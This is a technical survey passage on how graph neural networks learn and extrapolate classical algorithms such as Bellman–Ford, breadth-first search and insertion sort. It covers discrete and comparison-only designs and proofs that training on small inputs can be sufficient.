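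Progressive loss, which Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi borrowed from the work on overthinking, made almost no difference to the number of floods. They also tried blocking the error signal between steps, so that an error at one step no longer adjusted how the network computed its state at earlier steps. None of the 23 copies then failed, but three that the researchers examined further still flooded when the neighbour count was raised to between 2.2 and 2.9. Even with the signal blocked, 10 of 23 copies failed when the network summed neighbours' vectors, and all 23 failed when it used a different rule for updating the state.

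With 23 copies, several of these differences could be due to chance. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi applied Holm's correction, which demands stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons, to eight main ones. Three remained significant at the usual 5% level:

- Summing caused more failures than averaging under ordinary training (corrected $p < 0.001$).
- Summing also caused more failures than averaging when training blocked the error signal (corrected $p = 0.012$).
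- Blocking the error signal improved node accuracy on the 800-node random graphs (corrected $p = 0.006$).

After correction for the eight comparisons, the difference between six floods under ordinary training and none with the signal blocked was no longer statistically significant, as its $p$-value rose from 0.031 to 0.156. The benefit of random starting states also lost significance. The researchers chose the comparisons after seeing the results, so even the corrected values are only a guide.

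The evidence about the neighbour count doesn't depend on these comparisons. Fixing the input to the same trained networks, on the same graphs, repaired all six failures without breaking any of the other 17 copies. The failure rate is much less certain, because six failures in 23 copies are compatible with a true rate from 10% to 48%.

### Comparing trained networks with the algorithm

Another way to find out what a network does is to compare it with one known to execute the algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, did this for graph attention networks, which merge messages by a weighted average. They wrote breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford directly into the weights, a technique called neural compilation. About 500 parameters were enough for either algorithm, so the architecture can represent both.

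Saldyt and Kambhampati then trained at least 128 networks on each algorithm in the usual way. On larger inputs, the average score was 94.82% for breadth-first search and 86.59% for Bellman–Ford. To measure how faithfully the networks followed the algorithms, they checked whether the networks predicted the hints correctly and gave weight to the same neighbours as the compiled version. In both respects, the trained networks resembled the algorithms only in the early steps. Networks that scored higher were not consistently more faithful. Some of the best networks for breadth-first search scored above 99% but still predicted the later hints badly.

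A wrong hint is stronger evidence that a network is not executing the algorithm than a mismatch with the compiled weights, because a network can implement the same algorithm in many ways. But even a wrong hint can mislead, since, as Saldyt and Kambhampati point out, a network may track the reached nodes internally and fail only to decode them as hints.

For Bellman–Ford, the architecture suggests that the network may work differently from the algorithm. In a standard graph attention network, an edge's length affects how much weight a message gets but isn't part of the message, so the processor has no direct way to add up the lengths along a route. The decoder receives the edge lengths again, and Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that some of the addition happens there. When they let the processor store edge lengths, the average score rose to 90.67%, but the best score rose only from 92.24% to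 92.72%. The lack of stored edge lengths made good solutions harder to find, but it didn't explain the remaining errors.

Training can even lead a network away from the correct algorithm. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued to train compiled networks, which start out exact, average accuracy fell to about 81%. Results varied widely with the order of the training data, and some networks remained perfect. Saldyt and Kambhampati attribute part of this instability to how they compiled the algorithms, which made individual numbers in the state hold critical information.

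Researchers can also examine the connections inside a trained network. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each connection contributes to the output, then searched for a small set of connections, called a circuit, that can perform the computation alone. It applied this method to a network that computes two steps of Bellman–Ford, trained on graphs of up to six nodes with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

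Ten of the network's 18,240 connections form a circuit. On graphs of up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had a slightly smaller error than the full network (0.0545, compared with 0.0578). Without those 10 connections, the error rose to about 21,900. The circuit matches the Bellman–Ford rule, so this network executes the algorithm.

He and colleagues then trained a network on two tasks at once: computing distances and deciding which nodes are reachable within two steps. The second task is a short breadth-first search. The network was right on every node in the test set, but it did not run a separate search. If $z$ is its internal value for the distance to a node, its score for "reachable" is

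$$2.6463 - 0.2927\,z$$

which is positive when $z$ is below about 9. Nodes that the network hasn't reached start with a distance of 1,000, so in the test graphs this cutoff separates them easily from the others.

Unlike breadth-first search, this rule depends on edge lengths. Multiplying all the lengths by a large enough number would leave the same nodes reachable, but the network would probably start to classify some of them as unreachable. As He and colleagues note, even their large test set of bigger graphs did not reveal the shortcut, so finding it required looking at the weights.

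### When a different procedure is acceptable

Someone who only needs a sorted list doesn't need the network to use insertion sort, and the benchmark's choice of algorithm can be a poor fit for a neural network. *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković, 2023) points out that these networks update all nodes at once, so to imitate a sequential algorithm they have to learn to leave most nodes unchanged at each step.

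They compared hints from sequential algorithms with hints from parallel ones for the same tasks. Their parallel sorting method, odd-even transposition sort, compares many neighbouring pairs at once and swaps those in the wrong order. It needs at most 64 rounds for 64 items, whereas bubble sort makes 2,016 comparisons one after another. The scores below are percentages on inputs of 64 items after training on inputs of at most 16.

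| Task | Source of hints | Message passing | Pointer graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Binary search | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| | Parallel search | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sorting | Bubble sort | 34.5 | 50.9 |
| | Odd-even transposition sort | 52.4 | 62.0 |
| Strongly connected components | Kosaraju's algorithm | 34.0 | 35.1 |
| | Parallel divide and conquer | 75.0 | 82.3 |

Engelmayer and colleagues also tested two other processors, and the parallel hints gave a higher average in all 12 comparisons. The evidence is weakest for sorting, where the standard deviation across the three seeds reached 26 points. The tasks also differed in how they presented the input and the answer, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole gain. Still, a network that departs from a sequential algorithm may be doing something that suits the network better.

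This defence works only if the other procedure is correct on the inputs that matter. Triplet-GMPNN gets about a quarter of the pointers wrong on insertion sort at 64 items, so it has not replaced insertion sort with another valid sorting method. Flooding is not a valid alternative either, because it agrees with breadth-first search only while the graphs are shallow or sparse. The distance cutoff is a better candidate, because it could be acceptable to a user who knows that all distances will stay well below it, but that user first has to know the cutoff exists.

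The procedure matters more when people use something other than the final answer. If they read the intermediate states as an explanation, or stop a run early and rely on its partial result, wrong hints are errors even when the final answer would be correct. The procedure also matters for Veličković and Blundell's plan to reuse a trained processor with new input and output layers. If the old decoder performs part of the algorithm, as Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect for Bellman–Ford, replacing the decoder removes that part.

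## Which networks stay exact on larger inputs, and what is built into them?

A few network designs have made no errors on test inputs up to 100 times the training size, and researchers have proved that some of the trained networks give correct answers at every size. In all of these designs, each step can pass only yes-or-no values or labels from a short list to the next step, and the input's numbers are handled outside the learned state. The designers chose these limits knowing how the task can be solved, so the exactness comes partly from the design and partly from training.

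### Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built a network in which every node and every edge carries one label from a fixed list. In breadth-first search, for example, a node's label can record whether the search has reached it. One step works as follows:

1. Each node scores its neighbours and itself, and takes a message only from the one with the highest score. This is called hard attention, and it prevents the dispersion that affects softmax.
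2. A small network combines the message with the node's current label, and the result is rounded to one label from the list. Edges get new labels in a similar way. In training the rounding starts soft and gradually becomes sharp.
3. A separate module updates the numbers, such as edge lengths or distances.

The learned part never sees the numbers themselves. For each node, a fixed rule marks the incoming edge with the smallest (or largest) number, and only this mark can influence the attention. But Dijkstra's algorithm also has to add up lengths along a route, so the numbers must be able to change. If $x_i$ is the label of node $i$ and $e_{ij}$ the label of an edge, the module computes

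$$s_i \leftarrow \text{inc}(x_i) + \text{keep}(x_i)\,s_i + \sum_j \text{push}(e_{ji})\,s_{ji}$$

$$s_{ij} \leftarrow \text{inc}(e_{ij}) + \text{keep}(e_{ij})\,s_{ij} + \text{push}(x_i)\,s_i$$

where $s_i$ and $s_{ij}$ are the numbers on nodes and edges, and inc, keep and push are learned switches with the value 0 or 1. Suppose node A is at distance 3 from the source and its edge to B has length 4. If A pushes its number and the edge keeps its own, the edge now holds 7, the length of the route to B through A. The network therefore doesn't have to learn addition, only when to add.

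Training used the hints as targets for the labels and numbers at every step, but gave no targets for which neighbour to attend to or how to set the switches. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used teacher forcing throughout, although it had lowered accuracy in ordinary networks. It works here because a correctly rounded label is identical to the true one, so the network never encounters slightly wrong states at test time.

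The networks were trained on the six SALSA-CLRS tasks, with graphs of at most 16 nodes. Averaged over five seeds, graph accuracy was 100% on every task at every size up to 1,600 nodes, where earlier networks had solved almost no graphs on most of the tasks. A single processor trained on all six tasks also scored 100%. Without the rounding, the network did no better than the earlier ones. As in the standard setup, the number of steps came from running the reference algorithm on each test graph.

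### Checking every transition

The design also makes it possible to check a trained network on all inputs at once. Each node receives exactly one message, which depends only on labels. If nodes have two possible labels, a node's own label and its sender's can combine in only four ways, however large the graph is.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked the possible transitions of their trained models and confirmed that each label changes as the algorithm requires. They also confirmed that the mark on the best edge raises that edge's attention score for every pair of labels. Otherwise, the network might not select the shortest edge. Because the models passed both checks, they take the same steps as the reference algorithm on a graph of any size. These checks apply only to the weights tested, and another training run could produce incorrect weights, although Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found training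 quite robust.

The list of labels also restricts what the network can do. With hard attention, for instance, a node can't average its neighbours' values in one step. Some CLRS-30 algorithms need transitions that this version can't make in one step, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova left the necessary extensions to later work.

Hints were essential. Without hints, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried only breadth-first search, the easiest case, and varied the training sizes, numbers of labels and training schedules. No version was perfect even on validation graphs, and Mohsenvand reports that node accuracy on 64-node graphs was only 79%.

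The best of these networks had used their labels to record distance from the source. A network with $k$ node labels could follow the search for about $k$ steps, and most of its correct pointers were within that distance. Adding labels might therefore have produced a perfect validation score without a rule that works at greater depths. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova recommend using as few labels as possible. Breadth-first search needs only two for nodes and two for edges, and a network with so few can't count distances. If such a network were perfect on sufficiently varied validation graphs, it would be right on graphs of any size.

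### Discrete Neural Insertion Sort

Mylonas and Spyropoulos had found that the official baseline sorted lists even though it predicted the hints badly. They adapted the discrete design to insertion sort, using smaller steps than the benchmark's hints. Each step compares two neighbouring elements. For example, in the list 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, the first three elements are already sorted and 3 is the next to insert. The algorithm compares 5 with 3 and swaps them, compares 4 with 3 and swaps them, then compares 2 with 3 and stops. It then inserts 1.

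Each position in the list is a node with edges only to the positions beside it. Six labels record each node's role, such as the left or right element of the current comparison, or the place where the next insertion will start. For every pair of neighbours, a fixed rule supplies the result of the comparison:

$$c_{uv} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_u > s_v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A learned gate takes the two labels and this result and either swaps the numbers or leaves them in place. Another learned part updates the labels so that the pair being compared moves left through the list.

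The end of an insertion is harder to handle, because the node where the next one starts may be far from the current comparison. Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a node that uses attention to collect information from all neighbouring pairs and sends the result to every position. They trained it with its own target, which is whether the current insertion has finished.

After training on lists of 16 elements, the network correctly sorted 100% of test lists of 16, 64 and 128 elements, and all its intermediate labels were right. The test is demanding because one wrong step can spoil a run, and sorting a random list takes an average of about 73 comparisons for 16 elements and about 4,200 for 128.

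Without the separate target for the extra node, the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16. It still had the same architecture and the comparison results, and it was still trained on the correct labels and numbers at every step. The extra node had access to everything it needed to detect the end of an insertion, but training on the other targets didn't teach it to.

Perfect scores at length 128 don't guarantee exactness at every length. The extra node uses an ordinary softmax over all neighbouring pairs. The scores fed into the softmax depend only on labels and comparison results, so they stay within fixed limits. The weight on the active pair must therefore shrink towards zero as the list grows, which could cause errors at some length.

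### The cold block

Mohsenvand's cold block learns from answers alone. Like the general block, it keeps a vector for every pair of items and applies learned yes-or-no tests to the two legs through each middle item, which he calls a witness when both tests pass. But it stores the input's numbers separately and lets them affect the pair vectors only through comparisons. Each loop has three parts:

1. For every pair of items, the block counts the witnesses for several different combinations of tests.
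2. It compares these counts in pairs, as the general block does, and passes on the results as bits. Other channels pass on only whether any witness exists.
3. It discards the pair vectors and builds new ones from the original input and the bits.

Sorting shows why exact counts are useful. In the list [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], suppose the tests select items that are smaller than the first item of a pair and larger than the second. For the pair (5, 2), the tests select 4 and 3, so the count is two. For (5, 4), they select nothing, so 4 comes directly before 5 in sorted order. The block can detect this by comparing the count with another count that is always zero. The rule works for lists of any length and numbers with any spacing. These tests are only an illustration, since a trained block learns its own.

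A small change in the weights usually doesn't change the result of a yes-or-no test, so training has no slope to follow. Mohsenvand computes the answer with the exact test but adjusts the weights using the slope of a smooth curve, a method known as straight-through estimation.

Twelve CLRS-30 tasks have answers that depend on the input's numbers only through comparisons. On nine of them, the cold block was right on every 64-item test input with every seed. The nine are the four sorting algorithms, minimum, binary search, quickselect, depth-first search and topological sort. On the other three, the cold block averaged 99.94% (activity selection), 99.86% (task scheduling) and 90.02% (strongly connected components).

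Some of these results depended on changes that Mohsenvand made after seeing earlier results. On quickselect, his first two runs scored 32.37% and 0.00%. He had trained on only five list sizes, and the networks made mistakes at sizes between them. When he trained on every size from 4 to 16 and applied the loss from the second loop onwards, all five seeds were exact. So the design made an exact solution possible, but it didn't ensure that training would find one.

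Mohsenvand proves that if a network receives only comparisons between numbers, replacing the numbers with others in the same order can't change any answer, right or wrong, regardless of training. He tested this with changes such as replacing each number with its cube or square root, and with similar changes to edge lengths that leave the shortest routes the same. None of 5,303,808 answers from 41 cold models changed. For the general block, which receives the numbers directly, the same kind of test on Bellman–Ford changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers.

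### Built-in route sums and the 250-town map

On the map of 250 towns, the cold block gave the correct previous town for every town, while the three general blocks got between 27 and 137 towns right after 71 loops. Of the 168 towns at least 40 roads from the source, two of the general blocks got none right and the third got 72.

The cold block extended its routes by one road per loop. Its state stopped changing after 71 or 72 loops, and this is the signal to stop, so no one has to run the reference algorithm to find the number of steps. After 80 loops, 1.4% to 1.7% of the general block's state was still changing with each loop.

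But the cold block did not learn to add up the length of a route. For shortest paths, it has a fixed rule that updates the length $D_{uv}$ of the best route found so far from town $u$ to town $v$:

$$D_{uv} \leftarrow \min\left(D_{uv},\ \min_{k \in K_{uv}} (D_{uk} + w_{kv})\right)$$

Here $w_{kv}$ is the length of the road from $k$ to $v$, and $K_{uv}$ is the set of middle towns that the learned tests admit. If the tests admit every town, this is the Bellman–Ford update, run from all sources at once. The network still has to learn which towns to admit and how to turn comparisons of route lengths into pointers. Mohsenvand builds rules like this into six weighted graph tasks and treats the results as an upper limit on what a learned version could achieve.

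A further experiment suggests that a cold block helps on Bellman–Ford even without built-in sums, though it doesn't make the network exact. Mohsenvand combined a general block with a cold one that never forms sums, trained this hybrid on eleven tasks, and tested it on graphs of 256 nodes. On Bellman–Ford it got 94.2% of pointers right, or 98.2% in a variant whose design made it easier to join two routes of equal length, compared with 85.5% for a network of two general blocks. On Prim's algorithm, the two general blocks did better than either hybrid. Each network had only one seed.

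### Proofs from trained weights

The cold block's perfect scores on CLRS-30 are measurements on test inputs, but for a simpler version of the block, Mohsenvand proved that trained blocks give correct answers at every input size. Most of these blocks determine whether one person is an ancestor of another, given a list of statements about who is whose parent. A language model with fixed weights reads the statements, and the block receives which names match and the direction of each parent-child relation. The block was trained on yes-or-no answers for lists of at most 16 statements.

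This version keeps three yes-or-no values for each pair of names. Once a value is on, it stays on, and switching on more values never makes a passing test fail. The tests depend only on these values and a limited number of input patterns, so a program can use the trained weights to list every case in a table. Two checks on this table then cover inputs of every size.

A single check can rule out a wrong yes. When the correct answer is no, the question's second person is outside the first person's family, meaning the first person and all their descendants. Everyone else in the statements is either inside or outside that family. Mohsenvand built one small template with an example of each kind of name in each possible place. Any value that switches on in a real list of statements also switches on at the matching place in the template. So if the block answers no on the template, it answers no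 on every list for which no is correct.

The other check ensures that the block finds every yes in time. It looks for a set of values that a single parent link acquires after some number of loops $t_0$, and that a longer chain acquires one loop after both of its halves have them. A chain of $L$ links then leads to a yes within

$$t_0 + \lceil \log_2 L \rceil + 1$$

loops. Going from one link to 1,000 takes only ten more loops, and the number of loops the block runs grows at the same rate.

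In 23 of 28 training runs, the block learned the task, and all 23 of these blocks passed both checks. The proof assistant Lean also verified the argument for nine of them. Mohsenvand extended the argument about chains three times after seeing which blocks it did not cover, but each extension is itself a valid proof. The proofs assume that the language model reads every statement correctly, that nobody is their own ancestor, and that the question names two different people.

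The checks also rejected the five runs that had not learned, including one whose fault was hard to find by testing. The block from that run needed two loops for every link in a chain, so it ran out of time on chains of four or more, but it gave only four wrong answers on 3,000 random lists of statements.

### How much of the algorithm does the design supply?

| Design | Supplied | Learned |
|---|---|---|
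| Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning | Labels, hints for every step, a mark on the best edge, addition, the number of steps | Whom to take a message from, how labels change, when to add or move numbers |
| Discrete Neural Insertion Sort | The chain, six labels, comparison results, targets for every step, a target for the end of each insertion | When to swap, how labels move, which pair the extra node attends to |
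| Cold block, comparison-only tasks | Exact comparisons and counts, the rule for rebuilding the state, the number of loops on three tasks | Which middle items to count, how to use the resulting bits |
| Cold block, weighted graph tasks | The same comparisons and counts, and a fixed rule for building routes | Which middle items to admit, how to turn comparisons into pointers |

Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge an obvious objection to their result, that the design contains a lot of knowledge about insertion sort. Two labels and one comparison result allow at most 72 cases for a pair of neighbours, and many of these never occur. A longer list only contains more instances of the same cases. The network therefore generalizes to longer lists mostly because its designers found a description of the algorithm that does not depend on length.

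One defence of these designs is that the transitions are still learned, and training can fail to find them. The 0% result without the extra target shows this, as does an experiment with Mohsenvand's simpler blocks on a task about which of two people is older. None of three runs learned the task when the output bits could count towards either yes or no, but all three did when he restricted the bits to count only towards yes. This evidence also supports the objection, though, because the extra target and the restriction both came from people who knew what the solution should look like.

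Mohsenvand's work on dynamic programming separates the two contributions more clearly. He wrote the textbook recurrences for three tasks into the cold block as fixed rules that use every middle item, and all seven trained models were exact. When he instead had the network learn which middle items the rules should use, accuracy fell to 97.85% on longest common subsequence, 74.61% on optimal binary search trees and 45.95% on maximum subarray. The network could have used every item, which was the correct choice, but it didn't learn to. Supplying the right operation doesn't always help. When he gave the cold block the products of coordinates needed to decide whether line segments cross, it scored 44.30%, near chance.

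A network can be exact without anyone specifying its internal states. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to do arithmetic on a grid of symbols. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell. It trained on recordings of what a correct program read, wrote and did next. The recordings left out the program's internal state, so the network had to learn what to remember. Because the grid can grow with the input, the network itself needs only a fixed amount of memory.

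The network was trained on 25 recordings of binary additions with at most three digits per number, and it learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. The tests included numbers made of a single repeated digit, on which an earlier network, the Neural GPU, had failed even though it could add random numbers 100 times longer than those in its training. Papazov and colleagues then extracted a finite-state machine from the trained network and proved that this machine always takes the same actions as the original program. The proof covers the neural network itself only under further assumptions about its numerical stability, which they support with tests.

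This answers the part of the objection about labels, since nobody gave the network a list of states. But the recordings still show every action in order, and they come from programs that Papazov and colleagues wrote by hand. The cold block needs no such record on the comparison-only tasks, where any method can supply the correct answers.

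## When can training on small inputs be proved sufficient?

The proofs about discrete networks apply to particular networks whose weights researchers checked after training. Other proofs show that any network of a certain form that fits certain small training examples well enough must give right or nearly right answers on much larger inputs. The most complete of these results are for a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps, and they require specially chosen training graphs and a loss that ordinary CLRS-30 training doesn't use.

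### Straight lines outside the training range

Most of the small networks inside a neural algorithmic reasoner use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied what such networks predict outside the range of their training data. They proved that along any line from the origin, the predictions soon become straight. If $v$ is a direction and $t$ the distance travelled along it, then for any further step $h$

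$$\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v$$

as $t$ grows, where the slope $\beta_v$ is constant. Suppose a network learns $x^2$ from inputs between −1 and 1 and continues beyond 1 with a slope of 2. At $x=3$ it predicts 5, but the right answer is 9.

The proof covers two-layer networks with infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions also became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range.

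A ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function, but only if the training data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that it learns the right function when the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when they restricted some inputs to positive values or held one input constant.

This led to the linear algorithmic alignment hypothesis, which is that a network can extrapolate an algorithm if its designers build the non-linear steps into the architecture or the inputs, so that the learned parts only have to be linear. Bellman–Ford, for example, adds and then takes a minimum. If the aggregation takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition. If the aggregation is a sum, the learned parts have to compute the minimum, and are unlikely to do so correctly outside the training range.

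The non-linear step can also be built into the inputs. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity, which depends non-linearly on the objects' masses and the distances between them. When they calculated the pull of each object on every other object beforehand and supplied it as an input, the network only had to add up the pulls, and it predicted much better for masses and distances outside the training range. In all their experiments, such changes helped less on inputs like those in training, where a network can approximate the non-linear step well enough.

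### A proof for the largest number of neighbours

Xu and colleagues proved their hypothesis for one simple task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. Their network counts each node's neighbours and takes the maximum over all nodes. The proof again assumes that networks are infinitely wide, and also that all nodes start with the same features.

The training graphs also have to be varied enough. For each training graph, let $a$ be the largest number of neighbours and $b$ the smallest, and let $N_a$ and $N_b$ be the numbers of nodes that have them. The theorem requires the vectors

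$$(a,\ b,\ aN_a,\ bN_b)$$

to span all four dimensions, which takes at least four sufficiently different graphs. Cycles can't meet this condition. In a cycle of $n$ nodes every node has two neighbours, so the vector is $(2, 2, 2n, 2n)$, and such vectors span only two dimensions however many cycles the training set contains.

In the experiments, networks trained on cycles, ladders or graphs with four neighbours per node made larger errors than networks trained on trees or general random graphs. Networks trained on complete graphs, in which every node is connected to every other, also did well. Yet complete graphs, like cycles, fail the condition because every node in a graph has the same number of neighbours. The condition is therefore sufficient for success but not necessary.

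For shortest paths, Xu and colleagues had experiments but no proof. Their theorem about linear functions doesn't apply, since distances and edge lengths are never negative and so can't cover every direction. Networks that took minimums extrapolated better than networks that took sums, but the training graphs mattered too. Error was lowest after training on graphs of medium density, and higher after training on very sparse or very dense ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that networks trained at either extreme learn a degenerate solution. In a very sparse graph there is often only one route to a node, so training includes few examples of choosing between routes. In a very dense graph, the shortest routes have few edges.

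### Bellman–Ford in one layer

The Bellman–Ford update, $d(v) \leftarrow \min_{u}\,\big(d(u) + w(u,v)\big)$, has the same form as a layer with minimum aggregation, which computes

$$h_v \leftarrow f_{\text{up}}\Big(\min_{u}\, f_{\text{agg}}\big(h_u,\, w(u,v)\big)\Big)$$

Here $u$ runs over the neighbours of $v$ and $v$ itself, with $w(v,v)=0$, and $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are small ReLU networks. If $f_{\text{agg}}$ adds its two inputs and $f_{\text{up}}$ returns its input unchanged, the two formulas are the same. Both functions are linear, and the ReLU units leave the numbers unchanged because none are negative.

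An example graph has a source S and three other nodes, A, B and C. The edge S–A has length 1, S–B has length 5, A–B has length 2 and B–C has length 1. Nodes that the algorithm hasn't reached start with a placeholder of 20, chosen to be larger than the sum of all edge lengths.

| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

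In step 2, the algorithm lowers B's distance from 5 to 1 + 2 = 3 by going through A. It also reaches C through B, but it uses B's old distance and gets 5 + 1 = 6. The true distance to C is 4, along S–A–B–C. That route has three edges, so the algorithm needs a third step to find it. Two layers that copy the algorithm perfectly would also return 6.

### A low loss as a guarantee

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that a low loss on a few small graphs can guarantee this behaviour on graphs of any size. They began with the smallest suitable network, which has one layer and five parameters:

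$$h_v \leftarrow \sigma\Big(c\,\min_u\, \sigma\big(a_1 h_u + a_2\, w(u,v) + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. Many settings of the parameters give the right answer, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ can double every number if $c$ halves the result. The training set has eight graphs, each a path with one or two edges. If the network's error is below $\varepsilon/20$ at every node of these graphs, then on any graph its output is within $\varepsilon d + \varepsilon$ of $d$ for a node whose correct distance after one step is $d$. With training errors below 0.005, for example, the output for a distance of 10 is between 8.9 and 11.1.

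Larger networks have more ways to fit the same examples, so the main theorem adds a penalty for every weight that isn't zero. The training loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{v}\big|h_v - d_K(v)\big| + \eta\,\lVert\theta\rVert_0$$

where $d_K(v)$ is the distance after $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford, $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training set, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. The training set consists mainly of paths with $K+1$ edges, most of which have length zero. If the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are small enough, then on every graph

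$$(1 - M\varepsilon)\,d_K(v) \ \le\ h_v \ \le\ (1 + M\varepsilon)\,d_K(v)$$

A network that reaches the minimum exactly therefore carries out $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford without error.

The proof works by counting weights. Suppose a network has two layers, each of its small networks also has two layers, and it has to learn two steps. Ten non-zero weights are enough to do this exactly. An eleventh would add $\eta$ to the loss, and the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than $\eta$, so a network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum can't have more than ten. With fewer than ten, it would make large errors on the training graphs. When the ten weights are in the right places, only a few scale factors remain unknown, and the training paths determine them. For this network, the theorem's conditions also keep $M\varepsilon$ below 5%.

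A small error in the distances can still make the network select the longer of two nearly equal routes, so the guarantee for a nearly minimal loss doesn't cover the pointers that networks must output in CLRS-30.

Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of non-zero weights, because that number changes in jumps. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which also pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They trained a two-layer network on two steps of Bellman–Ford, using the theorem's graphs and eight more short paths. They tested it on small cycles, complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, and dense random graphs. The average relative error was 0.6% with the penalty and 28.8% without it.

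They also tested the networks on sparse random graphs with about five neighbours per node. To run six steps, they applied the same two-step network three times in a row. The table gives the average relative error in percent.

| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
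| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 0.4 |

For two steps, the error hardly depends on the number of nodes, even without the penalty. The penalty matters more when the network runs repeatedly, because it keeps the errors from building up.

### Which algorithms can a network learn from finitely many examples?

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended the idea beyond Bellman–Ford. Their general theorem depends on how fast the outputs can change. Let $f^*$ be the algorithm's answer and $f$ the network's, and let $x_i$ be the training example most similar to a new input $x$. Then

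$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|$$

The middle term is the training error. The other two are small if $x$ is close to $x_i$ and neither function changes quickly. For instance, if each function changes by at most twice the distance the input moves, and every possible input is within 0.01 of a training example, the error on a new input is at most 0.04 plus the training error. Wittig and colleagues limit how quickly the network's output can change by adding a weight penalty to the loss.

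This argument needs a finite training set in which some example is close to each possible input, even though there are infinitely many graphs. Such a set exists when the network has a fixed number of layers, the input numbers stay within a fixed range, and the aggregation takes a minimum, maximum or mean. A minimum doesn't depend on how many neighbours send the same message, so a node with a thousand neighbours can count as close to a node with three if the messages they receive have nearly the same values.

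Wittig and colleagues show that these conditions cover a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps and many problems that dynamic programming can solve. One is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. It becomes a shortest-path problem if each node stands for the number of items considered so far and the total weight of those chosen. Each item takes one Bellman–Ford step, so the guarantee holds for any weight limit but only for a fixed number of items.

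Their list also includes PageRank, which measures each node's importance in a network of links. This example adds little, because their formula starts every node at 1 and averages over each node's neighbours, so every node stays at 1.

In general, the theorem shows only that a suitable training set exists, and finding one can take a great deal of computation. For $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford, however, Wittig and colleagues give an explicit set of $K+1$ paths. Each path has $K$ edges, and every number on it is zero except one, either the starting value or an edge length, which equals a large constant $x$. If the loss is within $\varepsilon \le 1/2$ of its minimum, the network computes every distance $d$ to within $\varepsilon(d+1)$ on graphs of any size. Their penalty uses absolute values, so gradient descent can be applied directly to the loss in the theorem.

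The constants in this theorem are far from practical. For two steps and small networks with two layers each, it requires the penalty's weight $\eta$ to be at least about 2 billion and $x$ to be at least about 90 billion. The experiments used 0.1 for $\eta$ and 50 for $x$. Wittig and colleagues outline ways to avoid such large values, for example by including the training paths at two different scales. The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, because they don't meet the theorem's conditions as stated, but they are still evidence that the training method works.

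A two-layer network trained on two steps, mostly with short paths, had an average relative error of about 0.3% both on mixed graphs with 64 nodes and on graphs with 1,024. The number of steps limited accuracy more than the number of nodes did. When Wittig and colleagues trained networks to predict three steps, the average error on 64-node graphs was about 154% with two layers and 0.75% with three.

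### Tasks that ordinary message passing can't learn

Some tasks are impossible for message-passing networks, whatever the training data. Wittig and colleagues prove that if all nodes start out identical, no message-passing network can compute shortest distances from a source or the total length of a minimum spanning tree. The result for shortest distances is unsurprising, because nothing in the input identifies the source, and marking the source solves that problem.

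Two graphs with six nodes each show why spanning trees are harder. The first consists of two triangles whose edges have length 1, with each corner of one triangle joined to a different corner of the other by an edge of length 10. The second is a ring of six nodes whose edges have length 1, with three edges of length 10 joining opposite nodes. In both graphs, every node has two neighbours at distance 1 and one at distance 10. All twelve nodes therefore receive the same messages at every step, and the network must give both graphs the same answer. But the minimum spanning tree has length 14 in the first graph, because it must include a long edge, and length 5 in the second.

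Marking a single node isn't enough for spanning trees in general. Wittig and colleagues show that a network can compute the tree's length if it runs once for each node, with that node marked, and combines the results. The impossibility result doesn't apply to CLRS-30, where nodes don't start out identical because each has its own position number.

Sums cause a different problem. If each node adds up its neighbours' messages, the network can count a node's neighbours exactly, and in a complete graph with $n$ nodes each node has $n-1$. If this count cannot change quickly between similar inputs, any two complete graphs of different sizes must be at least some fixed distance apart. There are infinitely many such graphs, so no finite training set can come close to all of them, and the general theorem does not apply. Limiting the number of neighbours removes this obstacle, as does dividing the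 sum by the number of nodes or neighbours.

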